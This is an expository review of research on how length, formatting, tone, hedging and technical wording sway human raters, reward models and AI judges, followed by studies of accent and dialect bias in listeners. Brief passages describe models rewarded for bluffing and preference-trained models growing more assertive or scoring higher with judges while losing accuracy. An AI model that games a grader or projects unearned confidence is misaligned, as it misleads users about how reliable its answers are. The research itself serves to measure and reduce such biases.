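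This is the opposite of what voters and raters tend to reward. A reward model that favors long, bulleted answers would lose points on Focus, which is useful in a test. But a model that only penalized length would gain points without judging whether an answer stayed on topic. In the Factuality subset, by contrast, answers with section headers were more often the right choice (2.83). In the mathematics subset, a phrase offering to help the user solve the problem step by step was also associated with the right choice (22.7). In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the checks.

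The highest odds ratio, 161, is for refusal phrases in answers to prompts about personal information, in the Safety subset. This may well not be a shortcut, because if the right response to a request for someone's private details is to refuse, a refusal phrase is part of the substance. Ravuru and Srivastava make a similar point about film reviews, where words like "excellent" predict a positive label because they express the opinion the task is about.

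They also did not test whether any reward model uses the patterns in RewardBench 2. In their own experiments on another task, which used a dataset of sentence pairs, the pattern with the highest odds ratio (10.01) had no reliable effect on either of the two models they trained. A model may therefore not learn a shortcut that is present in its training data, and the only way to find out is to test the model.

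### Early AI judges

AI judges could in principle check facts more thoroughly than a hurried voter. The first experiments gave mixed results, but they tested models that are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write twelve versions of the answers to 40 everyday questions. Some versions had factual errors, such as recommending ten cups of coffee a day in an answer on stress, and some had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each came in a long form of about 100 words and a short one of about 50. GPT-4, Claude 1, crowd workers and 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries then compared the versions in pairs. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%.

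| Version | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct with grammar mistakes, long | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Crowd workers preferred a long answer with major errors to a short correct one, by a margin equivalent to winning about 58% of votes. GPT-4 penalized major errors, but it rated a long answer with several minor errors 110 points above the short correct one. In some of its written explanations, it identified the errors but still chose the longer answer. This may be partly because the instructions told the AI judges to consider the level of detail.

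The experts rated correct answers in a learner's flawed English 216 points above fluent answers with major factual errors, whereas GPT-4 rated them 90 points below. The expert ratings rest on only 200 comparisons, and agreement between raters was poor. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, experts and crowd workers reached 0.08, and the two AI judges 0.51. When Wu and Aji asked for separate judgments on accuracy, helpfulness and language, GPT-4 became much better at penalising factual errors, but the crowd workers did not.

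### Judge scores and concrete measures

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked whether the models an AI judge prefers also do well on tests with right answers. They studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. Across eight leading models, its scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's but at only 0.51 and 0.40 with two collections of conventional tests, which correlated at 0.94 with each other. With only eight models, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.9. The abstract's claim that judge preferences do not correlate with concrete measures is stronger than these figures allow.

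The team then asked judges for an overall verdict and separate ones on five criteria. Averaged over four judges, the tested models' style scores correlated with their overall scores at 0.999, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. The high correlation for style doesn't prove that style decided the verdict, because a judge that likes an answer overall may also rate its style highly. But conciseness counted for almost nothing, although the instructions listed it as a criterion.

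A further experiment changed the answers themselves. The researchers took a model with a high score and altered all its answers in one respect at a time:

- Changing one important fact in each answer cost the model 13% of its score.
- Compressing each answer as far as possible cost 63%, although the instructions said to keep every factual claim.
- Rewriting each answer in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone cost 96%.

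These changes are hard to compare in size. One false statement in a long answer is a small edit, while extreme compression can make a text hard to follow even if every claim survives. Still, a reader who acts on the false statement is worse off than one who gets a terse or rude answer, but the judge penalized the false statement less.

Training on preferences widened the gap between the two kinds of measure. Feuer and colleagues compared three small models before and after direct preference optimization. The judge's score rose by 5 to 23 points, while average accuracy on tests of world knowledge fell by 1 to 2 points. Safety improved in all three models, by 0.4 to 5 points, and instruction-following improved in two, though many of these changes were within the margin of error. All three runs used UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, and the judge was also a version of GPT-4, so part of the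 rise in judge scores may reflect preferences shared by the labeller and the judge.

### Newer judges under pressure

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a larger test called JudgeBiasBench. It starts from pairs of answers from HelpSteer3-Preference in which people had chosen the better one. For most of the biases it tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the pair so that the worse answer gained an attractive feature and the better answer lost it. In the paper's example, the right answer just states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, while the wrong one has a bold heading and mentions careful calculation. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked that the better answer was still better, and the team discarded pairs that failed.

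Seven of the twelve biases concern the writing: length, citations, attractive formatting, assertiveness, flattery, emotional tone and concrete detail. Two concern the surrounding text, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer the worse answer. The others are the order of the answers and statements about the writer's gender or race. The main measure, the Bias Sensitivity Rate, is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong when the bias is introduced.

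| Judge | Length | Formatting | Emotional tone | All biases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 22.3% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 6.7% | 11.8% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.5% | 10.2% |

The three stronger judges, all from 2025, were far less sensitive than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Of the three, o4-mini was most sensitive to length and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to formatting. Emotional tone had less effect on all three, so the warmth that wins votes on Chatbot Arena seems to influence these judges less, at least when it accompanies a worse answer.

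The overall sensitivity rates probably overstate the bias of the better judges. They count only verdicts that changed from right to wrong, but any rewriting can tip a close decision, and some verdicts change from wrong to right. Across all 4,504 test pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, a net loss of 93 correct verdicts, or about 2 percentage points of accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, a net loss of more than 21 points.

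Zhou and colleagues also tested seven reward models. Two of them were almost equally accurate on the original pairs, at 83.0% and 83.1%, but their overall sensitivity rates were 11.4% and 23.3%. An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown this difference. The less sensitive model came from Skywork's second series, which Zhou and colleagues say was trained on more and cleaner data. Because the benchmark deliberately sets style against quality, its rates reveal little about how often style misleads judges in everyday use. Judges released since 2025 may do better.

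The table below lists the main effects. The measures differ, so effect sizes are comparable only between rows with the same measure and source.

| Feature | Raters or data | Measure | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens longer | Showdown users (Scale AI) | Win rate, with ties possible | 67% |
| 2,000 tokens shorter | Showdown users (Scale AI) | Win rate, with ties possible | 20% |
| Very positive tone against neutral | Chatbot Arena visitors (Arena) | Win rate | 64% |
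| Very positive tone against negative | Chatbot Arena visitors (Arena) | Win rate | 78% |
| Clear, distinct sections | HH-RLHF (Bravansky and colleagues) | Linear coefficient | 0.206 |
| Longer and more detailed | SHP (Bravansky and colleagues) | Linear coefficient | 0.170 |
| More than 300 words | RewardBench 2, Focus (Ravuru and Srivastava) | Odds ratio for being the rejected answer | 6.39 |
| Section headers | RewardBench 2, Factuality (Ravuru and Srivastava) | Odds ratio for being the chosen answer | 2.83 |
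| Long with major errors against short and correct | Crowd workers, 2023 (Wu and Aji) | Difference in Elo rating | +55 |
| Extreme compression | AI judge, 2024 (Feuer and colleagues) | Loss of benchmark score | 63% |
| One important fact made false | AI judge, 2024 (Feuer and colleagues) | Loss of benchmark score | 13% |
| Length added to the worse answer | o4-mini (Zhou and colleagues) | Bias Sensitivity Rate | 30.5% |
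| Formatting added to the worse answer | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Zhou and colleagues) | Bias Sensitivity Rate | 22.1% |

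## Confidence, hedging and learned wording

"The capital of Australia is definitely Sydney" sounds more confident than "I think it's Canberra", but only the second is right. Linguists use "hedges" or "weakeners" for words that express doubt, and "intensifiers", "boosters" or "strengtheners" for words that express certainty. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts "might", "perhaps" and "unclear" as hedges, and "clearly", "definitely" and "undoubtedly" as boosters. A sentence with neither, such as "It's Canberra", is a plain statement. Expressions within each group also vary in strength. A scoring prompt in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) ranks "almost certain" as more assertive than "very good chance".

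Ideally, an answer sounds as sure as it is likely to be right. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 45% confidence are right 45% of the time. Calibration is hard to judge when confidence is expressed in words, because "possible" stood for anything from 17% to 89% in the experiments the paper reviews, and speakers also hedge just to be polite. Still, a well-placed hedge helps readers judge how likely an answer is to be right, so raters have good reason to take hedges into account.

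### Assertive wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether confident wording makes raters miss mistakes. They asked five language models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and changed the style with hidden instructions. One pair of instructions asked for either a cautious and uncertain answer, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", or an authoritative and persuasive one. Another pair varied complexity by asking the models to use either short words, as if talking to a child, or long words and technical terms, as if they were experts.

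This produced 1,500 answers, including some written without a style instruction. One group of crowd workers rated their overall quality, a second looked for specific errors and was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and a third rated how assertive and complex they were. The three researchers then checked 300 of the answers for each type of error. The table shows how often the second group and the researchers found a factual error or a misstatement of something in the request. It leaves out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% to 24%.

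| Style | Factual errors, crowd workers | Factual errors, researchers | Misstated request, crowd workers | Misstated request, researchers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Crowd workers reported fewer factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, while the researchers found more. The crowd workers reported errors in cautious answers at more than half the researchers' rate, but in assertive answers at only about one eleventh of it.

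Hosking and colleagues rated 300 answers spread over five styles, so each of their figures rests on about 60 answers. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is about eight errors and could be chance. The safer conclusion is that crowd workers saw far fewer errors in assertive answers, although the researchers' own ratings don't suggest that there were fewer. The researchers also concede that these ratings are not strictly unbiased.

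The models wrote a new answer for each style, so these answers are not counterfactual pairs. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and to contain fewer claims that could be wrong. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model normally gave a recipe, but when instructed to be cautious, it explained how to make ordinary gin.

An earlier experiment by the same team suggests why raters miss errors. Raters were shown some answers that belonged to a different prompt. They rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, though the mismatch didn't make the answers any less true. They seem to have formed an overall impression and let it influence their judgment of the facts. Raters who find checking laborious could rely on a confident tone in the same way.

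Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality. Different people gave the two ratings, so one rater's mood alone can't explain the correlation. Assertiveness may raise quality ratings, or good answers could sound more assertive because they are good.

Hosking and colleagues also report what they call preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning on a large amount of human preference data may have raised Llama 2 13B's assertiveness more than its quality. At the same rated quality, it sounded more assertive than Command 52B. But the two models come from different developers and differ in size and training data, and Command had also been tuned on preference scores, by another method. A proper test would train copies of the same starting model, one with each method.

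### Reward scores for doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that built JudgeBiasBench, looked for the same bias in a reward model in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They used an open-source OpenAssistant model to score answers to questions about capital cities, worded with 30 common phrasings such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82 and those expressing uncertainty −1.86.

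So the reward model penalized expressions of confidence as well as doubt. An intensifier lowered the score by 3.2 points and a hedge by 5.9, so "I'm certain it's Canberra" would also score lower than "It's Canberra". A bias toward longer answers can't explain this, because both markers add words. However, the test did not vary how well founded the doubt was, and a hedge on a fact that anyone can look up may deserve a lower score.

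The team then searched four of the reward model's training datasets, one of them synthetic. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, and intensifiers in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones. When the two texts in a pair differed in their markers, the plain text was chosen 9% more often than the strengthened one, and the weakened text 9% less often than the plain one. The plain text was therefore chosen in roughly 52% to 55% of these pairs, depending on whether the 9% is a relative difference or a difference in percentage points.

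The reward model's preference is far stronger. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 5.9 points means the plain statement should win 99.7% of the time. The model may have amplified a slight preference in its training data. Alternatively, the test may exaggerate the effect, because responses of a few words differ in little except the marker. In a long answer, one "perhaps" would be only one of many features that affect the score.

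Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training and found that base models produced more hedges than intensifiers, while models trained with human feedback did the reverse. According to Ulmer and colleagues, Leng and colleagues reported in 2025 that a reward model and a model trained with direct preference optimization both favoured high-certainty answers. Lamparth and colleagues argue that penalizing length removes hedges, which would help explain why a model trained with a length penalty became overconfident.

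A grader with no taste in style can have the same effect. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that tests which mark answers only as right or wrong reward bluffing. It proposes giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a mistake, where t is a stated confidence threshold. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

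which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a mistake costs three points, so a model gains by answering only if it is more than 75% sure. With t at 0, mistakes cost nothing and even a wild guess beats admitting ignorance.

Penalties on hedging can also be deliberate. A model that hedges everything is hard to prove wrong, so *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to write image captions, penalizes excess hedging. Longer captions are allowed more uncertain phrases, and each phrase over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so a caption with five too many keeps about 61% of its reward. The penalty targets systematic hedging, but the formula counts phrases without checking whether each doubt is justified.

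### What readers do with hedges

A model that stops hedging can mislead people even without using words like "definitely". Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants the beginnings of answers to difficult trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on ones that expressed certainty, but looked up about 90% of the hedged answers.

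In a separate game, new participants played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right to rely on the answer. In the first 20 rounds, one group saw five confidently worded wrong answers and another saw five hedged right ones. All other answers had appropriate markers. On those answers, the first group averaged 86%, and the second averaged 98% in its later rounds. The confident wrong answers apparently did more lasting damage to people's use of the markers than the hedged right ones.

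Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which confident speakers persuade at first but lose credibility once they prove wrong. People who rate training data usually get no feedback on whether the answer they picked was right, so a confident but wrong answer may never lose credibility with them.

Hedges help most when they fall on actual errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to exactly the dialogue turns where an AI partner was wrong, and people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. When it instead placed hedges according to the AI partner's own uncertainty, only 69% of the hedged turns were wrong, and people distinguished correct turns from wrong ones about as well as they did without hedges.

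### AI judges and hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduces EMBER, a test of whether hedges and intensifiers change an AI judge's verdict. GPT-4o inserted the 20 most frequent markers of each type from Zhou and colleagues' work into existing answers, and people then checked that the results read naturally.

In the first task, the judge sees a question, a reference answer and one answer to mark as correct or incorrect. In the second, it sees an instruction and two answers and must pick the correct answer. The table gives the judges' accuracy on GPT-4's correct answers in the first task and on the answer pairs in the second.

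| Judge | Single answer, plain | Single answer, intensified | Single answer, hedged | Pair, both plain | Pair, only the right answer hedged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

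Most judges, like the OpenAssistant reward model, ranked plain answers first, intensified answers second and hedged answers last. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception on single answers, where it accepted slightly more of the hedged ones. GPT-4o lost 19 points on hedged single answers but only 5 on pairs. Some hedges were strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a strict judge could reasonably treat an answer that opens this way as a refusal to commit. That is a weaker reason to reject the hedged answer in the paired task, where the other answer is wrong.

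The bias was large enough to reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers.

Nine people did the first task on 100 answers, three for each version. They were 87.3% accurate on plain answers, 87.3% on intensified ones and 87.0% on hedged ones. This doesn't contradict Hosking and colleagues, whose raters had to find the facts themselves. People who have a reference answer have little need to rely on how confident an answer sounds. The AI judges had the same reference answers, so the effort of checking is a less likely explanation for their errors.

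### Evidence from newer models

All five of EMBER's judges are now old, and later evidence on hedging is less direct. JudgeBiasBench includes assertiveness among its twelve biases, and its stronger judges from 2025 were far steadier overall than GPT-3.5 Turbo. But *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found less improvement. Across twelve bias tests, not specific to hedging, the median of five 2026 judges changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. EMBER's findings may therefore still apply to newer judges, though these averages don't measure how judges treat hedging.

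A newer result suggests that reward models don't inevitably penalize hedges, and that how they score hedges depends partly on their training data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports how a reward model's margin, the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, correlated with differences between the two answers. The correlation was 0.34 for length but only 0.07 for the number of hedges. After training on pairs in which the chosen answers contained more hedges, the correlation with hedges rose to 0.26. Those chosen answers were also longer and had more exclamation marks, so hedging was not the only feature that the training could have rewarded.

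### Long words and the reader's effort

Formal and technical wording is separate from confidence. "Exercise works" is simple and assertive, while "Aerobic training may attenuate hypertension" is technical and hedged. Raters do not fully separate the two. Hosking and colleagues found that answers in simple words tended to seem less assertive.

*Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports that 86.4% of 110 Stanford students admitted to using more complicated words in an essay to make it sound more valid or intelligent. Oppenheimer then ran five experiments, also with Stanford students, to test whether this works.

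In the first, 71 students read an excerpt from an application to study English literature and decided whether to admit the writer. For the most complex version, Oppenheimer replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus wherever a longer one fitted. The originals averaged 0.67 on a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance). Versions with a third of the replacements averaged −0.17, and the most complex versions averaged −2.1.

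Mechanical replacement can produce clumsy sentences, so one of the next two experiments avoided it and the other used it to simplify a text. In the first, students read either a simpler or a more complex published translation of a paragraph by Descartes. When they knew the author was Descartes, they rated his intelligence at 6.5 out of 7 for the simpler translation and 5.6 for the more complex one. When they did not know, the ratings were 4.7 and 4.0. In the second, Oppenheimer replaced the long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones, using a similar mechanical rule. The rating of its author rose from 4.26 to 4.80 (Cohen's d = 0.44). If mechanical replacement itself lowered ratings, the simplified version should have scored lower than the original.

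Oppenheimer proposes that readers judge an author as less intelligent when the text is hard to read. Two further experiments made the text harder to read without changing the words. A hard-to-read font lowered the author's rating from 4.50 to 4.04. Printing with low toner raised the rating from 4.0 to 5.0, presumably because readers could see why the page was hard to read and overcorrected for it.

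The results all point in the same direction, but each is statistically weak. Oppenheimer describes the effects of complexity in the first two experiments as significant at the 5% level, but the test statistics he gives correspond to p-values of about 0.09 and 0.06. The effect in the third is right on the threshold. He also warns that Stanford students may be unusual in working through difficult vocabulary to reach the content.

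Hosking and colleagues' data seem to conflict with Oppenheimer's, because complexity correlated at 0.53 with rated quality. The two findings are compatible if able writers use longer words for good reasons. Oppenheimer cites research in which students who used more long words had higher exam grades. Good texts would then tend to contain more long words, even though adding long words to a finished text would make it worse. The instruction to write like an expert may also have changed the content of the models' answers. The researchers found factual errors in 18.6% of the complex answers and 25.0% of the simple ones, though with about 60 answers of each kind, this gap could be due to chance.

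### Restyled research ideas

Long words don't tire AI judges as they do people, so the effort of reading may matter less to them. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how six AI judges respond to the same research idea written in different styles. For their benchmark, SciStyleBench, they took 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers and used DeepSeek-V3 to produce 15 versions of each. Nine versions, including the original, are meant to keep the substance. Some are wordier, more confident or more insistent on the idea's novelty, and others present the idea as part of a grand vision. The other six add substance, remove it or introduce flaws in the reasoning, sometimes with a showy style as well.

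Their Style Bias Index compares each restyled version with a neutral paraphrase of the same idea. The published formula also subtracts the score of a plain version from both, but this cancels, leaving the average of

|score of restyled version − score of paraphrase|

The index averaged 0.566 across four general-purpose judges. The formula ignores the sign of each difference, so the index does not show whether grand or confident wording raised or lowered scores, and random variation in a judge's scores would also increase it. Clarity scores changed the most, by 1.185. Some of that change may be justified, since rewriting a text can make it clearer or more confusing.

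A second measure compares a sound idea in plain wording with a weak idea in persuasive wording. The four judges scored the sound idea higher only 55.4% of the time, but individual results without background literature ranged from 1% for Llama 3.1 8B to 94% for Qwen3.5 4B. Ties count as failures, so the measure doesn't distinguish a judge that scores both ideas equally from one that scores the weak idea higher.

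Restyling also changed which ideas ranked highest. It changed 4.6% of the places in the top five and 15.9% of those in the top 30, which matters if a laboratory funds only the highest-ranked ideas. Prompting judges to consider the influence of style raised the success rate on the second measure only from 55.4% to 57.1%. A separately trained model that described the style to the judge raised it to 89.9%, but the Style Bias Index fell only to 0.501.

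None of the 15 versions isolates technical vocabulary, so SciStyleBench can't show whether AI judges share the students' dislike of long words. Tests of jargon on Skywork's reward models address that question more directly.

The effect of a long word on human readers depends largely on what it adds. "Lowers systolic blood pressure" is more exact than "is good for your heart", and a doctor would probably prefer it. "Ameliorates" rarely means more than "improves". Oppenheimer expects experts to read jargon more easily than novices do, and notes that experts may take a lack of jargon as a sign that the writer is an outsider. A rater who knows the field may therefore reward a technical term that slows down the person who asked the question.

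## How people judge speakers and writers by dialect and accent

Technical vocabulary can mark a writer as an insider, and grammar and pronunciation also reveal people's backgrounds. A dialect is a variety of a language with its own vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. The standard variety is also a dialect, the one that schools teach and employers expect. An accent is pronunciation alone, so it doesn't appear in writing, but a dialect's grammar can. *Hear, hear! A review of accent discrimination at work* (Hideg, Shen and Koval, 2024) distinguishes regional accents from non-native ones, in which people carry sounds and intonation from their first language into one they learned later. A register is a way of speaking or writing that suits an occasion, such as a job interview or a chat with friends. Speakers of every dialect change register, so casual wording alone is not a sign of a nonstandard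 dialect.

Linguists have found that nonstandard dialects follow their own rules. Speakers of African American English (AAE) can leave out "is" and say "She so calm", but only where a speaker of Standard American English could shorten the verb, as in "She's so calm". Standard speakers don't shorten "is" at the end of "I know how calm she is", and AAE speakers don't leave it out there. For this reason, Johnson and VanBrackle (2012), in *Linguistic Discrimination in Writing Assessment*, initially put "errors" in quotation marks when they mean features of AAE. A learner who writes "Is important that you are disciplined" has not yet mastered a rule of English, whereas an AAE speaker who writes "It important" is following a rule of AAE. Johnson and VanBrackle add that AAE varies among its speakers and that not all African Americans use it.

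### The matched-guise technique

Listeners who rate a speaker with a regional accent as less intelligent may be reacting to the accent, the voice or the content. In Montreal in 1960, the psychologist Wallace Lambert and three colleagues devised a way to separate these. As Soukup recounts in *On matching speaker (dis)guises*, they translated a French philosophical passage of about two and a half minutes into fluent English, and four bilingual men recorded both versions. Listeners rated the recordings believing that each came from a different person. Since the voice and the content were the same, any difference between one man's two ratings must come from the language or the way he read it. French-speaking listeners, like English-speaking ones, tended to rate the men higher when they spoke English, so the French speakers were not simply favouring their own group.

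Schiffman notes that the technique works only if the speakers can pass as native in both varieties. Its main attraction, according to *Evaluational reactions to spoken French and English in Montreal* (Laur, 2016), is that researchers can study reactions to speech without asking people directly for their opinions. Someone who denies any prejudice against a dialect may still rate its speakers lower. Two recordings of the same words in different accents are the spoken equivalent of a counterfactual pair, and researchers have since adapted the idea to test language models with written text. As with rewritten answers, other features can change along with the intended one, for example if a speaker reads more slowly or with less energy in one accent.

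Other experiments keep the recording the same and change what listeners believe about the speaker. In a 1992 experiment by Rubin, American listeners heard a lecture by a native speaker while looking at a photograph of either a white or an Asian face. Those who saw the Asian face tended to report a foreign accent that was not there, and they understood less of the lecture. Peters (2023), in *The philosophical debate on linguistic bias*, objects that the mismatch between face and voice may have disrupted comprehension. He cites a 2015 experiment by McGowan in which listeners understood Chinese-accented English better when they saw an Asian face than when they saw a white one. Expectations about a speaker can therefore also improve comprehension.

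### Status and warmth

Researchers usually sort the traits that listeners rate into three groups: status (such as intelligence and social class), solidarity (trustworthiness and belonging to the listener's own group) and dynamism (energy and liveliness). In 2012, Fuertes and colleagues combined 116 effects from 20 studies of standard and nonstandard accents, counting foreign and minority accents as nonstandard. Across all traits, speakers with standard accents were rated higher by d = 0.82, a large effect.

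Two later syntheses cover job applicants. *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?* (Spence, Hornsey and colleagues, 2024) combined 139 effects from 4,576 participants. Schulte, Basch and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 3,615 raters, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants*. The last column of the table converts each difference into the chance that a random rating of a standard speaker is higher than a random rating of a nonstandard speaker, assuming both sets of ratings follow bell curves of equal width.

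| Synthesis | What listeners rated | Advantage of standard speech, in standard deviations | Equivalent win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fuertes and colleagues | All traits | 0.82 | 72% |
| Schulte and colleagues | Competence | 0.70 | 69% |
| Schulte and colleagues | Suitability for hiring | 0.51 | 64% |
| Schulte and colleagues | Warmth | 0.17 | 55% |
| Spence and colleagues | Suitability for hiring | 0.47 | 63% |

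The more prestigious variety's advantage in competence is about four times its advantage in warmth, and listeners can rate the less prestigious variety higher on warmth. In *Accent and Social Class Effects on Status and Solidarity Evaluations*, 60 American undergraduates rated speakers of standard British English higher than speakers of standard American English on status but lower on solidarity. Listeners often rate native speakers of nonstandard dialects well on warmth too, but they often mark foreign accents down on both warmth and competence. One exception is *Would you respect a norm if it sounds foreign?*, in which 128 participants rated a speaker with a foreign accent as more pleasant than a native speaker (d = 0.50) and did not rate the two reliably differently on trustworthiness or education.

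Hideg and colleagues report that people in Canada saw women with a Mandarin Chinese accent as warmer than women with a native accent. Their perceived warmth made the women with a Mandarin Chinese accent seem more suitable for jobs in traditionally feminine industries, but not in masculine ones.

Peters objects that the synthesis by Fuertes and colleagues did not correct for the tendency of journals to publish positive results, and that the listeners were rating strangers about whom they knew almost nothing else. People rely less on stereotypes when they have specific information, such as a CV. The first objection has some support, because Peters also cites a report of seven unpublished German studies that together found no disadvantage for foreign accents. But Schulte and colleagues checked for publication bias and found that it had only a limited effect on their results. The second objection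 applies less to people who rate text for training data, since they usually know only what the text reveals about its anonymous writer.

Hideg and colleagues give two explanations for the disadvantage. An accent can bring to mind a stereotype about a group, or it can make speech harder to follow, and listeners may judge the speaker worse for that effort. The second resembles Oppenheimer's explanation of why readers rate authors who use long words as less intelligent. Spence and colleagues' results fit neither explanation perfectly. The disadvantage was larger in jobs that depend on communication, as expected if employers worry that the speaker won't be understood, but it did not depend on how strong the accent was.

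According to Freie Universität Berlin, Schulte and colleagues found no evidence that human-resources professionals were less biased than others, and applicants fared no better when the interviewer also spoke a nonstandard variety. But in a 2020 British study that Peters describes, lawyers and professional recruiters who assessed mock interviews showed no consistent preference among British accents, although the general population did.

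Most of these are judgments about a person, and a listener who thinks a speaker sounds uneducated can still accept that the speaker's answer is right. A 2003 study by Boyd, which Peters also describes, is closer to a test of how people judge quality. School principals and teacher trainers in Sweden assessed recordings of five foreign-born teachers. Their ratings of the teachers' grammar and vocabulary did not match more objective measures, and depended partly on the teachers' accents. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers made a similar mistake when they marked irrelevant answers as less factual. Boyd's study included only five teachers, however, so it can't show how common the mistake is.

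### Whether an accent makes a statement less believable

*Why don't we believe non-native speakers?* (Lev-Ari and Keysar, 2010) tested whether an accent affects belief in what someone says. American listeners heard 45 trivia statements, such as "Ants don't sleep", and marked how true each one seemed on a 14-centimetre line. Three of the speakers were native, three had a mild foreign accent and three had a heavy one. Listeners might assume that foreigners know less about trivia, so Lev-Ari and Keysar made clear that the speakers were only reading out the experimenter's text. To reinforce this, they had each listener first record a few statements, supposedly for future participants.

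The first experiment used data from 28 listeners. In the second, 27 new listeners learned that the study was about the effect of difficult speech on belief, and they also rated how hard each speaker was to understand. The table gives the average distance from the "definitely false" end of the line, in centimetres.

| Listeners | Native accent | Mild accent | Heavy accent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Not told the purpose | 7.59 | 6.95 | 6.84 |
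| Told the purpose | 7.47 | 7.52 | 6.90 |

The first group marked accented statements closer to "false" by about 5% of the line's length. The second group seem to have corrected for a mild accent but not a heavy one. Lev-Ari and Keysar conclude that listeners mistake difficulty in understanding a statement for a sign that it is false. Readers in Oppenheimer's low-toner experiment also appear to have corrected when they could see what made the text hard to read.

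Different people spoke with each accent, so the experiments did not use matched guises. The statistical analysis allowed for differences among listeners and among statements, but not among speakers. Three voices per accent are also too few to rule out an effect of the individual voices. Still, the same mildly accented speakers did as well as the native speakers in the second experiment, which would be surprising if listeners simply disliked their voices.

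Later attempts to find the effect have often failed. Peters lists three studies by Souza and Markman (2013) that used the same method, also with native English listeners, and found no reduction in belief. Studies with Dutch, French and Swiss-German listeners found no reduction either. A 2017 experiment by Gibson and colleagues found a benefit. Listeners expected foreign speakers to make mistakes, so when one said something implausible, they were more likely to assume the speaker had meant something sensible.

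Peters describes a 2007 experiment by Frumkin in which people watched videos of eyewitnesses giving the same testimony with or without a foreign accent. Accent accounted for 14% of the variation in credibility ratings and 30% of the variation in ratings of deceptiveness. Peters calls these effects small, but for two groups of equal size they correspond to d values of about 0.8 and 1.3, which are large by the usual standards. Stereotypes about the speaker can affect judgments of eyewitnesses more than judgments of people who read out trivia, because a jury has to decide whether an eyewitness is honest.

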